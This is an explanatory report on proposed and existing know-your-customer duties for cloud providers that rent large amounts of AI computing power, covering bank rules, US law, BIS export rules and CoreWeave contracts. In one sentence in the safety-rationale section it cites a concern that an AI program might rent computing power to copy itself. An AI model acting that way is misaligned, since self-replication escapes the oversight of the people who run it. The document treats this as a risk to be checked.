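# Enhanced Due Diligence for High-Compute Cloud Customers: What Each Duty Would Require and What It Would Reveal

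## What enhanced due diligence means, in banking and for rented computing power

Enhanced due diligence is the deeper set of checks that a business runs on customers it considers higher risk. Banks developed the practice as part of know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require them to establish who a customer is before serving them. In recent years, researchers, technology companies and governments have proposed that cloud providers run the same kind of checks on the customers that rent the most computing power for artificial intelligence (AI).

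Each proposal draws on a short list of duties. A cloud provider would have to verify the customer's identity, identify its owners, ask what the computing power is for, monitor how the customer uses it, and periodically repeat the earlier checks. It might also have to report to a regulator, and to refuse or cut off customers who fail the checks.

### How AI developers rent chips

Developers train and run the largest AI models in data centers that hold tens of thousands of specialised chips. Building one requires a large upfront investment, so many developers rent all or part of one. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement, infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the customer rents servers, storage and chips over a network and runs its own software on them. Someone who pays to use a finished model, such as a chatbot, is not a customer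 in this sense, because they do not choose what the chips run.

The best-known companies that rent out computing power are the hyperscalers, the few very large general cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Specialist GPU clouds are newer, smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips (graphics processing units, or GPUs, are the most common kind). Resellers own little or no hardware. They buy capacity from a provider and sell it on, and the provider may never deal with the final user. The provider may know that a reseller has rented 5,000 chips without knowing whether one laboratory uses them all or fifty laboratories use a hundred each.

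Some of the biggest AI developers use their own company's chips or rent from a company they have close ties to. Heim and colleagues cite OpenAI's ties to Microsoft and Anthropic's ties to Amazon and Google, as of 2024. A developer that trains on its own company's chips has no rental contract to check, so Heim and colleagues would treat internal supply like a sale. Otherwise, a firm could escape the rules by calling its use internal.

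### Why some people want the largest renters checked

One reason is export control. The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but a company does not have to own a chip in order to use it. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, pointed out that Chinese firms could rent the same chips over the internet, and that US cloud providers had no obligation to verify who their customers were before letting them in. (The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that runs export controls, narrowed that gap in November 2026 with a licensing rule.)

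Egan and Heim did not want a blanket ban on renting computing power to China, because they thought it would reduce American companies' market share and push Chinese firms toward their own hardware. They also thought that renting chips gave governments more control than selling them. Nobody can recall a chip once it has been exported, and its new owner can combine it with others unseen. A rented chip stays in the provider's building, and the provider meters its use and can cut the customer off. These controls help only if the provider knows who the customer is.

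The other reason is safety, and it applies to domestic customers too. More computing power in training typically yields a more capable model, and Egan and Heim list automated hacking and help with biological weapons among the things a highly capable model might do. A list of the largest renters would identify many of the companies able to build one. Governments otherwise depend heavily on what AI companies report about themselves, and Heim and colleagues warn that those companies have growing incentives to obscure the results. Cloud providers' records would give governments a second source. In a footnote, Egan and Heim also mention that an AI program might try to rent computing power to copy itself, and they want providers to make sure that every customer is a legitimate legal entity.

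These two reasons call for different facts. For export control, a cloud provider mostly needs to know who the customer is and where its owners are, while for safety it needs to know what the customer is building, because a well-known American company could pass every identity check and still train a dangerous model.

### Three levels of checking in banks

The Recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force, FATF (2012), set the international standard for banks, and countries adapt them to their own systems when writing them into law. Under the Recommendations, financial institutions keep records, verify identities and act against illicit flows of money. The task force last amended them in June 2026. An earlier change, in February 2025, put more weight on proportionality by requiring countries to allow and encourage simpler checks where the risk is low.

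The main US statute is the Bank Secrecy Act. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) writes rules under it, and examiners use a manual from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC) to assess banks.

Banks must first identify every customer. Before opening an account, a bank must obtain the customer's name, address and identification number, along with a date of birth for an individual or a physical location for a company. It must verify these details within a reasonable time after the account opens, using documents, such as certified articles of incorporation, or other means, such as a public database or a reference from another bank. The regulation, available in full in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal rules), requires enough verification for a "reasonable belief" that the bank knows the customer's true identity. If the bank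 can't form that belief, its procedures must specify when to turn the customer away, what the customer may do with the account while the bank tries to verify their identity, when to close the account, and when to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), a confidential report to the authorities. The bank also checks the name against government lists of terrorists and keeps the identifying details for five years after the account closes.

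A bank may rely on another institution's identification of a customer they share, but only if the reliance is reasonable, the other institution is subject to anti-money-laundering rules and overseen by a federal regulator, and it certifies every year that it runs its anti-money-laundering programme. If cloud providers faced equivalent conditions, they could not rely on a reseller to identify the final user until lawmakers had put resellers under rules of their own.

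Ordinary due diligence also covers every customer, and it aims to understand what the customer wants the account for. According to FFIEC's *Customer Due Diligence*, the bank must learn enough about the nature and purpose of the relationship to draw up a risk profile. For a low-risk customer, this may take no extra questions, since the type of account makes the purpose obvious. For a company, the bank must also identify the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. The US ownership threshold is 25% whatever the customer's risk, although some trusts and other entities are exempt. The bank then uses the profile as a baseline for the transactions it would expect from such a customer, and looks for those that do not fit.

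US banks have no general duty to repeat all this on a fixed calendar. They update customer information when normal monitoring finds a material change, and a change of owner, an unexplained jump in activity or a subpoena may each prompt a review. Banks used to have to identify and verify a company's owners again each time the company opened another account. In February 2026 FinCEN limited this to the first account, cases where the bank learns of facts that cast doubt on the information it holds, and whatever the bank's own risk procedures require. On 17 November 2026 it proposed to write the change into the rule permanently, with comments due by 19 January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), welcomed the idea because it saw little value and much friction in collecting the same details repeatedly.

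Enhanced due diligence is the next level up, and a customer can be placed there in two ways. First, the bank may decide on it after its own assessment, based on the products the customer uses, the kind of customer they are, or where they do business. FFIEC does not prescribe a set of risk categories, and a single indicator does not necessarily determine a customer's risk. Second, existing rules and guidance may single out the type of account or customer. Examples are accounts that foreign banks hold at US banks, private banking for foreigners, foreign political figures, and businesses such as money transmitters.

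At this level, the bank mostly asks more questions and reviews the answers more often. FFIEC suggests asking for the source of the customer's wealth, financial statements, the expected volume of transactions, and the names of major customers and suppliers. The statute, reproduced in a 2006 rulemaking notice on govinfo, also requires the US bank to identify the owners of certain foreign banks whose shares do not trade publicly.

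Private banking shows the whole sequence. FFIEC's *Due Diligence Programs for Private Banking Accounts* describes special rules for accounts that require a minimum deposit of at least $1 million, are owned by or benefit a non-US person, and have a bank employee acting as the client's personal contact. Suppose such a client deposits $5 million, says it came from selling a shipping company, and expects to make a withdrawal every quarter. The bank takes reasonable steps to identify everyone who owns the account, find out whether any of them is a senior foreign political figure, and confirm that the money came from the sale. It also records quarterly withdrawals as the expected use, so it would look into daily transfers to strangers. If one of the owners is a government minister, the bank must also look for the proceeds of corruption. The bank's procedures must cover when to refuse the account,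 freeze transactions, file a SAR or close the account if it cannot complete the checks.

A compute threshold would be more like that $1 million line than like a risk rating, because it too goes by size. But the private banking rule also tests for foreign ownership and a personal banker, and even then FFIEC expects the bank to vary the depth of its checks with the client. A threshold based on computing power alone would cover both a national weather service and a secretive start-up, and the provider would still have to decide how closely to check each.

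### From the bank to the cloud

The table pairs each bank duty with its nearest equivalent for high-compute customers, who rent enough AI computing power to trigger the enhanced checks. The bank column follows the US rules. The cloud column gives the general form of each duty, and the details vary across laws and proposals.

| Duty | What a bank does | What a cloud provider would do |
|---|---|---|
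| Identity | Obtains name, address and identification number, then verifies them | Verifies the legal existence and address of the company that rents the chips, and of the final user behind a reseller |
| Ownership | Identifies people with a 25% stake or with control | Does the same, and traces the chain up to the ultimate parent, the company at the top |
| Purpose | Learns the nature and purpose of the account; for riskier clients, the source of funds | Obtains a declared purpose, such as training a new model or running an existing one for users |
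| Monitoring | Compares transactions with the expected use | Compares the amount and pattern of computing with the declared purpose |
| Re-verification | Updates its records when events or doubts call for it | Repeats checks after a change of owner or a jump in use, or at fixed intervals |
| Reporting | Files SARs | Reports suspicious customers, and perhaps every customer above the threshold |
| Refusal | Declines, freezes or closes the account | Declines the contract, suspends access or ends it |

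Banks and cloud providers differ most in what they can monitor, though the monitoring row does not show this. A bank carries out its customer's transactions, so it sees the payer, the payee and the amount. Cloud providers usually design their services so that they do not see a customer's code or data, and customers with valuable models prefer this. Providers do have billing records and basic technical data on how their hardware is working. Heim and colleagues think these are probably enough to measure how much computing a job has used and to tell whether it trains a large model or runs an existing one. They are not enough to establish what kind of data went into the training or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. The provider would need direct access to the customer's code and data for that, or a form of "confidential computing" that would let customers prove such things without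 revealing the rest. This form of confidential computing still needed research when Heim and colleagues wrote.

So a customer might declare that it is modelling proteins but train a general chatbot instead, and the meter readings could look much the same. Banks have incomplete information too. A bank can see a payment to a chemical supplier, but not which chemicals were bought. Still, its routine records are more direct evidence of whether an account is being used as stated than a count of chip-hours is for a training run.

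High-compute customers are also few and large. A bank has to sort through many accounts, and many of the procedures described above exist to find the few that deserve attention. The cloud scheme covers only a few customers to begin with, so a provider can review each one individually. Heim and colleagues had in mind customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Nobody sells computing on that scale to a stranger, so the provider has probably learned a good deal about the customer during the sale, and a duty to collect the same information again might achieve very little.

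### Added information

A duty's value beyond the sale depends on its added information, meaning what it gives a provider or regulator that they did not already hold in verified and usable form. A company's claim about its owners is unverified until someone compares it with another source. A fact in a salesperson's notes is unusable to compliance staff who never see them, which is why FFIEC suggests that banks search the data they already keep for lending, marketing and fraud detection.

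Added information can take four forms. Suppose that a start-up rents 10,000 chips for a year.

In the simplest case, enhanced due diligence gives the provider a new fact. For example, a provider that knows a start-up's name and chief executive might ask about ownership for the first time and learn that a foreign holding company has a 60% stake.

A duty can also lead the provider to check a fact it already has. The start-up gave its place of incorporation when it signed the contract. The provider now looks the start-up up in the official company register and finds either a matching entry or a record that the company dissolved two years ago. A matching entry is still useful, because the provider can now rely on something it had only been told.

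A duty may also give a known fact to someone who didn't have it. The provider's billing system has recorded the 10,000 chips since the first day, so the provider learns nothing by reporting the number, but the regulator may be hearing of the start-up for the first time.

The last form is a statement that now carries a penalty if false. During the sale, an engineer at the start-up mentioned that the chips were for drug discovery. Under the new duty, a director signs a certificate saying the same thing, and the law makes a false certificate an offence. No one has tested the claim, but lying is now riskier, and a prosecutor would have a document to work from.

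Some duties yield none of the four. When a bank asked a company to name its owners for a third account, and the names matched those it had verified for the first, the bank usually gained only a duplicate form.

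## Laws and proposals that would place these duties on cloud providers

Most of these duties exist only in proposals. US officials have tried to impose some of them since 2021, at first because foreign hackers were renting American servers and more recently because Chinese companies were renting chips they could not buy. The second concern led to a binding rule, in force since 19 November 2026. It applies to customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

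### Identity checks on foreign customers

*Executive Order 13984* (Trump, 2021), issued in January 2021, the day before Trump left office, required the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make US cloud providers verify the identity of every foreign person who opens an account. The order does not mention AI. It was aimed at hackers, who could rent a server, attack from it and move to another before investigators obtained any records, and who were even harder to trace when they rented through foreign resellers.

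The order has no size threshold. It covers free trials and small shared servers as well as whole machines, so a hobbyist in Lisbon with a five-dollar server would face the same check as a laboratory renting 10,000 chips. The order therefore requires ordinary know-your-customer checks rather than enhanced due diligence. It also treats any company organised under US law as a US person, whoever owns it, so the Delaware subsidiary of a Beijing company would fall outside it.

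An executive order of this kind binds the department, and providers have no duties under it until the department issues a final rule. Trump gave Commerce 180 days to propose one, but it took three years. Commerce asked for input on the idea in September 2021, received 21 comments, and published the full proposal on 29 January 2024 as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

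By then, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 had directed Commerce to require a report whenever a foreign person used a US cloud provider to train a large AI model that could help with hacking. It had also directed Commerce to make US providers responsible for identity checks by their foreign resellers. The 2024 proposed IaaS rule combined the two orders. It would have covered any US person selling infrastructure as a service, including US resellers. A foreign reseller would have had to give information about large training runs to its US provider, which would have passed it to Commerce.

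Providers could have applied for an exemption from the identity checks by showing that they followed good security practices to prevent abuse. Some commenters thought exemptions would defeat the purpose of the 2021 order. The bureau reported that others expected the checks to fail because skilled hackers would get around them.

Comments closed on 29 April 2024, and Commerce had not issued a final rule when Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. That day he revoked Biden's order, which had called for the training reports and the reseller checks. Trump's own 2021 order, the basis for the identity checks on direct foreign customers, remained in force. Commerce's current plans for the proposal are unclear. A final rule along the same lines would still not cover American customers.

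The delay also keeps Commerce from using a stronger power in the 2021 order, which would let it restrict or ban cloud accounts for particular foreign persons, or for foreign persons in countries that hackers use heavily. Trump barred Commerce from imposing those measures until 180 days after the identity rule becomes final.

### Proposals that included American customers

In May 2023, Microsoft's *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* called for know-your-customer duties and for government licensing of the most capable AI models and the data centers that run them. It extended the banking term to mean that the developer of a powerful model would know which cloud the model runs on and, for sensitive uses, who its customers are.

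Egan and Heim turned the idea into a scheme for compute providers later that year. A provider would verify the identity of any customer whose use passed a compute threshold, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government. Officials could then examine the case and, if necessary, have the provider limit or suspend access. Unlike the 2021 order, the scheme would apply based on how much compute a customer uses rather than the customer's nationality, so it would cover both American and French start-ups that passed the threshold.

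Egan and Heim gave the US government four jobs. It would set the threshold with industry and revise it over time, so that the rules continued to cover frontier developers without burdening everyone else. It would also write the record-keeping and reporting requirements, and hire the staff to run and enforce the scheme, whom they thought it did not yet have. Finally, it would have to persuade other countries to adopt similar rules, because otherwise customers could avoid the checks by renting compute abroad. The paper was a policy proposal without an accompanying bill, and no government has adopted the scheme as a whole. Biden's order, issued the same month, October 2023, had narrower cloud provisions that covered only foreign customers.

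California came closest to enacting such a duty. Senate Bill 1047, introduced by State Senator Scott Wiener in 2024, mainly set safety obligations for AI developers, but one clause covered anyone operating a "computing cluster". The bill defined a cluster as machines connected by a network of over 100 gigabits per second and theoretically able to perform at least 10^20 operations per second. That is roughly 50,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, depending on the numerical precision of the operations.

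The duty would have begun when a customer used enough computing to train a "covered model", which until 2027 meant mainly a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. The operator would then have had to:

- collect the customer's identity, contact details, means and source of payment, and business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
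- check the information again before each further use on that scale
- log the internet addresses and times of access
- keep records for seven years and give them to the state attorney general on request
- be able to shut down the customer's models promptly.

Much of the list matches the 2021 executive order, including the cryptocurrency wallet addresses. The purpose question and the shutdown capability were new. The requirements also applied regardless of the customer's nationality, so a San Francisco laboratory would have had to answer the same questions as a foreign one.

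The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly to regulating models by their size and cost, regardless of how they were used. He did not single out the cluster clause, but Wiener's successor bill, SB 53, omits it and regulates developers. Newsom signed SB 53 a year later.

### Why renting a chip was not an export

Export controls developed separately and for a long time did not cover cloud computing. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this position to January 2009, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through a cloud was not subject to its export rules. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. It considered something an export only if it crossed a border, as a shipped chip or a downloaded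 program does. When an engineer in Shanghai logs in to a server in Oslo, the engineer receives the results of a calculation, but the chip does not cross a border.

Since November 2023, US rules have required exporters to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country, even if the company itself is somewhere else. BIS repeated this in its May 2026 *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. Yet the same company could still rent the chips from a cloud provider, a gap Egan and Heim had pointed out. There were exceptions for weapons and military-intelligence uses, and in May 2025 BIS warned that these could apply to chips used for training AI models.

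BIS could also make customer checks a condition of individual licences and approvals. In 2024 it opened a programme to approve trusted foreign data centers in advance. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that approved data centers might have to accept inspections by US officials and limit the computing they supply to countries of concern. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the agency reviews licences for selling certain chips to China. Applicants must describe how they will verify customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, according to EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips*. These conditions can be strict, but they apply only to companies that seek a licence or approval.

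The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would change the underlying law to let Commerce control certain foreign persons' remote access to restricted technology, much as it controls exports. The bill itself would not specify what cloud providers must ask customers, since Commerce would still have to write the rules. To become law, it also needs the Senate's approval and the president's signature. It had apparently not become law by mid-November 2026, since Wiley wrote then that export controls had not barred data centers from offering this kind of remote access before the new BIS rule.

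### The November 2026 remote access rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted without the bill by regulating the chips that go into a data center according to who will use them. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export or re-export advanced AI chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, in some cases. The requirement applies when the party doing so has "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data center that will provide a significant volume of computing to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. BIS reviews applications case by case. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

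The embargoed group, known as Country Group D:5, has more than 20 members, including China, Iran and North Korea. Whether the rule applies depends on where the customer or its parent has its headquarters, so a data center in Norway can need a licence because its customer is headquartered in Shenzhen. The news article *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) can mislead on this point because it describes the rule as covering data centers in embargoed countries.

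"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the export-control measure of computing power. A chip's TPP is its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, leaving aside a shortcut that skips zeros, so its TPP is about 15,800:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

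12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or about 333 of the newer B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000 each. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, renting 760 H100s for a year would cost about $13 million. That is a large amount for a cloud customer but far below the scale of the California clause.

Suppose the Norwegian data center orders 4,000 H100s from a US supplier and has agreed to rent 1,000 of them to a Singapore company with a parent in Shenzhen. Those chips have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million. If the supplier knows about the agreement, it needs a licence before it ships. The wording suggests that the licence must cover all 4,000 chips, since all would go into a data center that will serve the customer. If the customer wanted only 500 chips, with a combined TPP of about 7.9 million, this part of the rule would not apply.

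BIS applies the threshold to the combined computing of "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). A customer with 400 H100s in Norway and 400 in Sweden would exceed the threshold only if the two sites are linked. The firm advises operators to consider separating the computing that serves covered customers from the rest.

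It is less obvious whether several customers count together, because BIS's introduction to the rule refers in one place to access for "an entity" and in others to "companies". Ten unrelated Chinese firms with 100 H100s each would exceed the threshold together, though none would come near it alone.

#### What a supplier or data center has to know

The licence requirement depends on what a company knows at the time of the transaction. Under US export law, knowledge includes both certainty and awareness of a high probability that something is true. The authorities can infer that awareness when a company ignores facts it already has or deliberately avoids learning them, so the Norwegian data center's supplier could not protect itself by asking its salespeople never to mention customers.

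A supplier that asks reasonable questions and is told a convincing lie may not have knowledge. Due diligence is meant to address this problem. BIS states that, as part of complying with the licence requirement, data centers, foreign chip factories and chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on whether persons in the covered countries directly or indirectly own or control them.

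This comes close to a know-your-customer duty for cloud providers, but it differs from the bank rules in what counts as a violation. A US bank breaks the law if it opens an account without following its identification procedures, even if the customer turns out to be harmless. Under the November rule, the violation would normally be an unlicensed transaction. A data center that checked nobody, and happened to have no covered customers, would probably have made no unlicensed transfer, although it would have failed to do what BIS expects.

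The duty continues after the chips arrive. The Norwegian data center might first rent its chips to a Danish drug company that leaves after a year, and the Shenzhen-owned firm might then want to rent 1,000 of them. The original supplier may have had no reason to expect this. The data center's owner or operator would need the licence, because the change of customer turns a permitted use into a restricted one. Morrison Foerster adds that this applies to whoever holds the chips, even if they had no part in the original sale. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not remove the requirement, because BIS does not apply its usual allowance for small amounts of US content here. Data centers that already served covered customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue.

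A separate part of the rule applies regardless of who the data center's customers are. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

#### How settled the rule is

The rule may still change, as BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which let it take effect before the public could comment. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be key topics. The firm also calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier data center arrangements "contestable". BIS had told companies for years that providing cloud capacity was outside its rules, and Wiley reads the new rule as narrowing that position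 without abandoning it.

Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule that BIS issued, according to the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) The same document formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that the government never enforced.

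### Other countries

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its duties mainly on those who develop, supply or use AI systems. The developer of a very large general-purpose model must notify the European Commission, but a company that only rents out the chips has no duty under the Act to investigate the developer. Britain and Singapore also appear to have no comparable duty for cloud providers.

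China requires identity checks for domestic cloud customers. Its Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law, in force since December 2022, requires users of cloud and certain other services to supply their real identity. Like the 2021 US order, the law is aimed at crime and sets no separate requirements for customers who rent large amounts of AI computing.

### How far US law falls short of a general duty

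| Instrument | Trigger | Customers covered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13984 (2021) | Having a cloud account | Foreign | Directs Commerce to write rules; does not bind providers |
| Egan and Heim's scheme (2023) | Computing above a threshold | All | Policy proposal |
| 2024 proposed IaaS rule | Having an account; for reports, training a large model | Foreign | Not final when Trump revoked part of its basis in January 2025 |
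| California SB 1047 (2024) | Enough computing to train a covered model | All | Vetoed September 2024 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Remote access to controlled technology | Certain foreign persons | Passed the House in January 2026; not law by mid-November |
| November 2026 remote access rule | More than 12,000,000 TPP | Headquarters or ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau | In force; open for comment |

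Only two rows, the policy proposal and the vetoed bill, cover all customers. If an American-owned start-up rents 10,000 H100s in Texas, none of these instruments obliges its provider to verify its identity, find its owners, ask what it is training or tell a regulator that the start-up exists. Sanctions law forbids the provider to serve people on government blocking lists, which gives it a reason to screen names, but the law does not set out an identification programme like the one banks must follow.

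A French laboratory renting the same chips in Texas would be in much the same position unless Commerce completes the 2024 proposal. Even a Chinese-owned customer may be outside the November rule if the data center is in the United States. BIS wrote the rule to cover exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, and an American data center's purchase of a chip from an American seller is none of these.

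Extending the duty to domestic customers would probably require a new statute. The 2021 order relies on emergency powers over dealings with foreigners, and export law concerns foreign access to technology. Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act to make American AI developers report on their own large models and computing clusters, but that requirement ended with the rest of the order and had never made cloud providers check their American customers.

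## What cloud providers already know about their largest customers

Even with no law requiring checks, the provider would know the American start-up renting 10,000 chips in Texas. At the illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, a year's rental costs about $175 million, so the provider has a financial reason to find out who its customer is. By the time the chips are running, the provider's salespeople, lawyers, finance staff and engineers have all dealt with the start-up and kept records. A new duty would add information only if it required the provider to improve those records or share them with someone else.

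Much of the public evidence about such records comes from CoreWeave, a specialist GPU cloud listed in the United States. The most detailed example is its *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, which the two chief executives signed in May 2025. Its *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, published the same year, differs in some revealing ways. CoreWeave blacked out parts of both. OpenAI and Meta are not typical customers, since they can bargain much harder than a start-up could.

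### From the sales call to the monthly bill

During the sale, the provider mostly knows what the customer chooses to tell it. This includes the names, job titles and contact details of the people negotiating for the customer. Google Cloud's privacy notice for its acquired cloud services lists these details, along with information about the "potential or existing engagement". The start-up would have to say how many chips it needs, from what date and for how long. Its engineers would probably also explain why, because the reason affects which chips and network would suit them.

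The provider then has to decide whether the customer can pay. A cloud company that borrows money to build a data center for one customer could lose heavily if that customer fails, so it has good reason to ask about accounts, funding and investors. Even after signing, CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI requires OpenAI to warn CoreWeave if it cannot pay, or expects to be unable to pay at some point in the next four months. CoreWeave's lenders have the same worry, and the agreement lets CoreWeave tell them who the customer is. One of CoreWeave's loan documents, which Boardroom Alpha reproduces, defines some terms by reference to an earlier OpenAI contract.

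Some customers pay in advance. Global Data Center Hub (2026) reported in *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* that CoreWeave's customers advanced it $2.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026. An advance protects the provider from default, so the provider has less commercial reason to study the customer's finances. A bank running enhanced due diligence, by contrast, would ask where such a large sum came from.

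The sanctions clauses in these contracts rely on the customer's word. OpenAI and Meta each promise that they have identified themselves accurately, are not in a country under US sanctions and are not on a US list of prohibited parties. The clauses don't require either company to supply proof or disclose who owns it. CoreWeave may well search the lists itself, but a search by name would miss a customer who gave a false name or whose hidden owner was on a list.

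CoreWeave's signed agreement with OpenAI gives the customer's legal name, OpenAI OpCo, LLC, and its address, a private mailbox ("PMB") on Market Street in San Francisco. For an unknown company, the same kind of entry would reveal little about where it works or who is behind it. OpenAI's affiliates, which are companies linked to it by majority ownership, can also order chips on the same terms. OpenAI can transfer the whole agreement as part of a merger or acquisition without CoreWeave's consent. It needs CoreWeave's consent to rent the service out to others, though it can use the chips to serve its own customers.

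The provider learns most about the hardware. An order form lists the type and amount of computing the customer has reserved for its exclusive use. Under CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI, OpenAI can request extra features, which CoreWeave must offer for a fee if they are practicable, and CoreWeave can't change the agreed technical specifications without OpenAI's consent. The provider's engineers therefore know which chips the customer has and how they are connected, which gives them some idea of what the cluster is suited to.

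Providers learn more when something breaks. According to CoreWeave's *Privacy Policy* (2026), the company collects support requests, attachments and messages from the Slack channels it shares with customers. An engineer at the start-up might write in such a channel that a training run has crashed for the third time that week, which would reveal that the start-up is training a model. That message could be more informative than anything in the contract. But the people reading it are trying to fix a machine and have no particular reason to compare it with what the start-up told the sales team.

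Billing records show how much hardware the customer has rented and for how long, but they can be incomplete. CoreWeave leaves payment details to outside processors and does not store full account information, so it may not have a ready record of which bank account the money came from. A customer that reserves capacity may also owe the same amount whether its chips are busy or idle. In that case, the bill shows only the most computing the customer could have used, and the provider needs other data to measure actual use.

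Those other data come from telemetry, the automatic measurements of hardware health. CoreWeave may monitor Meta's use of the service and compile statistics for internal business purposes, as long as they do not identify Meta. OpenAI allows only statistics about CoreWeave's own performance, such as uptime, error rates and the share of capacity in use, provided they are not detailed enough to expose OpenAI's data or confidential information. OpenAI also rents "bare metal", whole machines on which it installs its own software, which generally gives the provider fewer places to observe from.

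Both customers bar CoreWeave from looking at the files they upload or create, except to comply with legal demands. Meta also allows access that CoreWeave needs to provide the service.

### Which records a customer could falsify

Heim and colleagues sorted the information available to cloud providers into five categories and judged how easily a customer could tamper with each. They drew on interviews with six providers, large and small, between October 2023 and February 2024, and on the privacy policies of six companies, including Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Google Cloud and CoreWeave. In their terms, a node is a single data center computer, which may hold several AI chips, and a cluster is a group of nodes working together.

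| Information | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Could a customer falsify or disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, card data, internet addresses, access times | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing records | Hardware requested, hours of use | Yes | Very difficult or impossible |
| Cluster-level data | Power consumption, network traffic between nodes | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, by altering the workload, probably at a cost in performance |
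| Node-level data | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some do | Partly, probably at a cost in performance |
| Workload contents | Code, data, hyperparameters (training settings that the developer chooses) | No | Providers normally cannot see it |

A provider can be quite sure that someone rented 10,000 chips for a year but much less sure who it was, because a customer's identifying details are among the easiest information to fake and the count of chips and hours is the hardest.

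The judgement about customer details covers everyone who uses a cloud, including a hobbyist with a stolen credit card. A start-up spending $175 million has to negotiate, sign a contract and keep paying, so a stolen card would be of little use to it. It could still be a real company, with real staff, funded by a backer it doesn't disclose. Heim and colleagues thought that exposing a well-resourced customer who was hiding its identity might require the methods banks use on risky clients, such as commissioning intelligence reports on the owners. According to their table, providers collect names and addresses, which is much less information than those methods would gather.

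The categories have held up reasonably well since 2024. CoreWeave's 2026 policy covers account details, payments, support messages and usage data, and excludes the data it processes on a customer's behalf. Heim and colleagues found that providers already gather cluster-level data, but the OpenAI agreement has since shown that a large customer can limit by contract what its provider compiles. Providers may be freer to study how smaller customers use the hardware, because those customers have less power to negotiate.

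The contracts have also become much larger. CoreWeave's backlog, the revenue it expects from signed contracts, was $55.6 billion in autumn 2025, according to Fortune (2025). CoreWeave reported $66.8 billion at the end of that year. By the third quarter of 2026, the backlog had reached about $132.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). That is about 36 times the quarter's revenue. With commitments this long, a provider will deal with the same few customers for years and have many chances to learn about them.

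### What outsiders can learn from published contracts

Outsiders can learn a lot about the very largest deals without access to a provider's records. In September 2025, Microsoft agreed to rent computing from Nebius, a specialist GPU cloud based in Amsterdam, at a new data center in Vineland, New Jersey. TechRadar's *Nebius and Microsoft to collaborate on multi-billion AI infrastructure agreement* puts the deal's value at $17.4 billion through 2031, rising to $19.4 billion if Microsoft takes more capacity or services. According to The Energy Mag's *Microsoft Committed $7 Billion Upfront in Nebius AI Deal* (2026), Nebius disclosed in its next annual report that Microsoft had committed to pay nearly $7 billion upfront and would owe its committed payments no matter how little it used the chips.

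These figures are enough for a rough estimate of the number of chips. Spread over five years, $17.4 billion is about $3.48 billion a year. At $2 per chip-hour, with 8,760 hours in a year:

$3,480,000,000 ÷ ($2 × 8,760) ≈ 199,000 chips

If the real price is $4, the answer falls to about 99,000. The estimate is crude, but an outsider can be confident that Microsoft is a high-compute customer under any seriously proposed threshold. The outsider cannot tell whose models the chips will run, because Microsoft is itself a cloud company and might use them for its own AI or rent them to somebody else.

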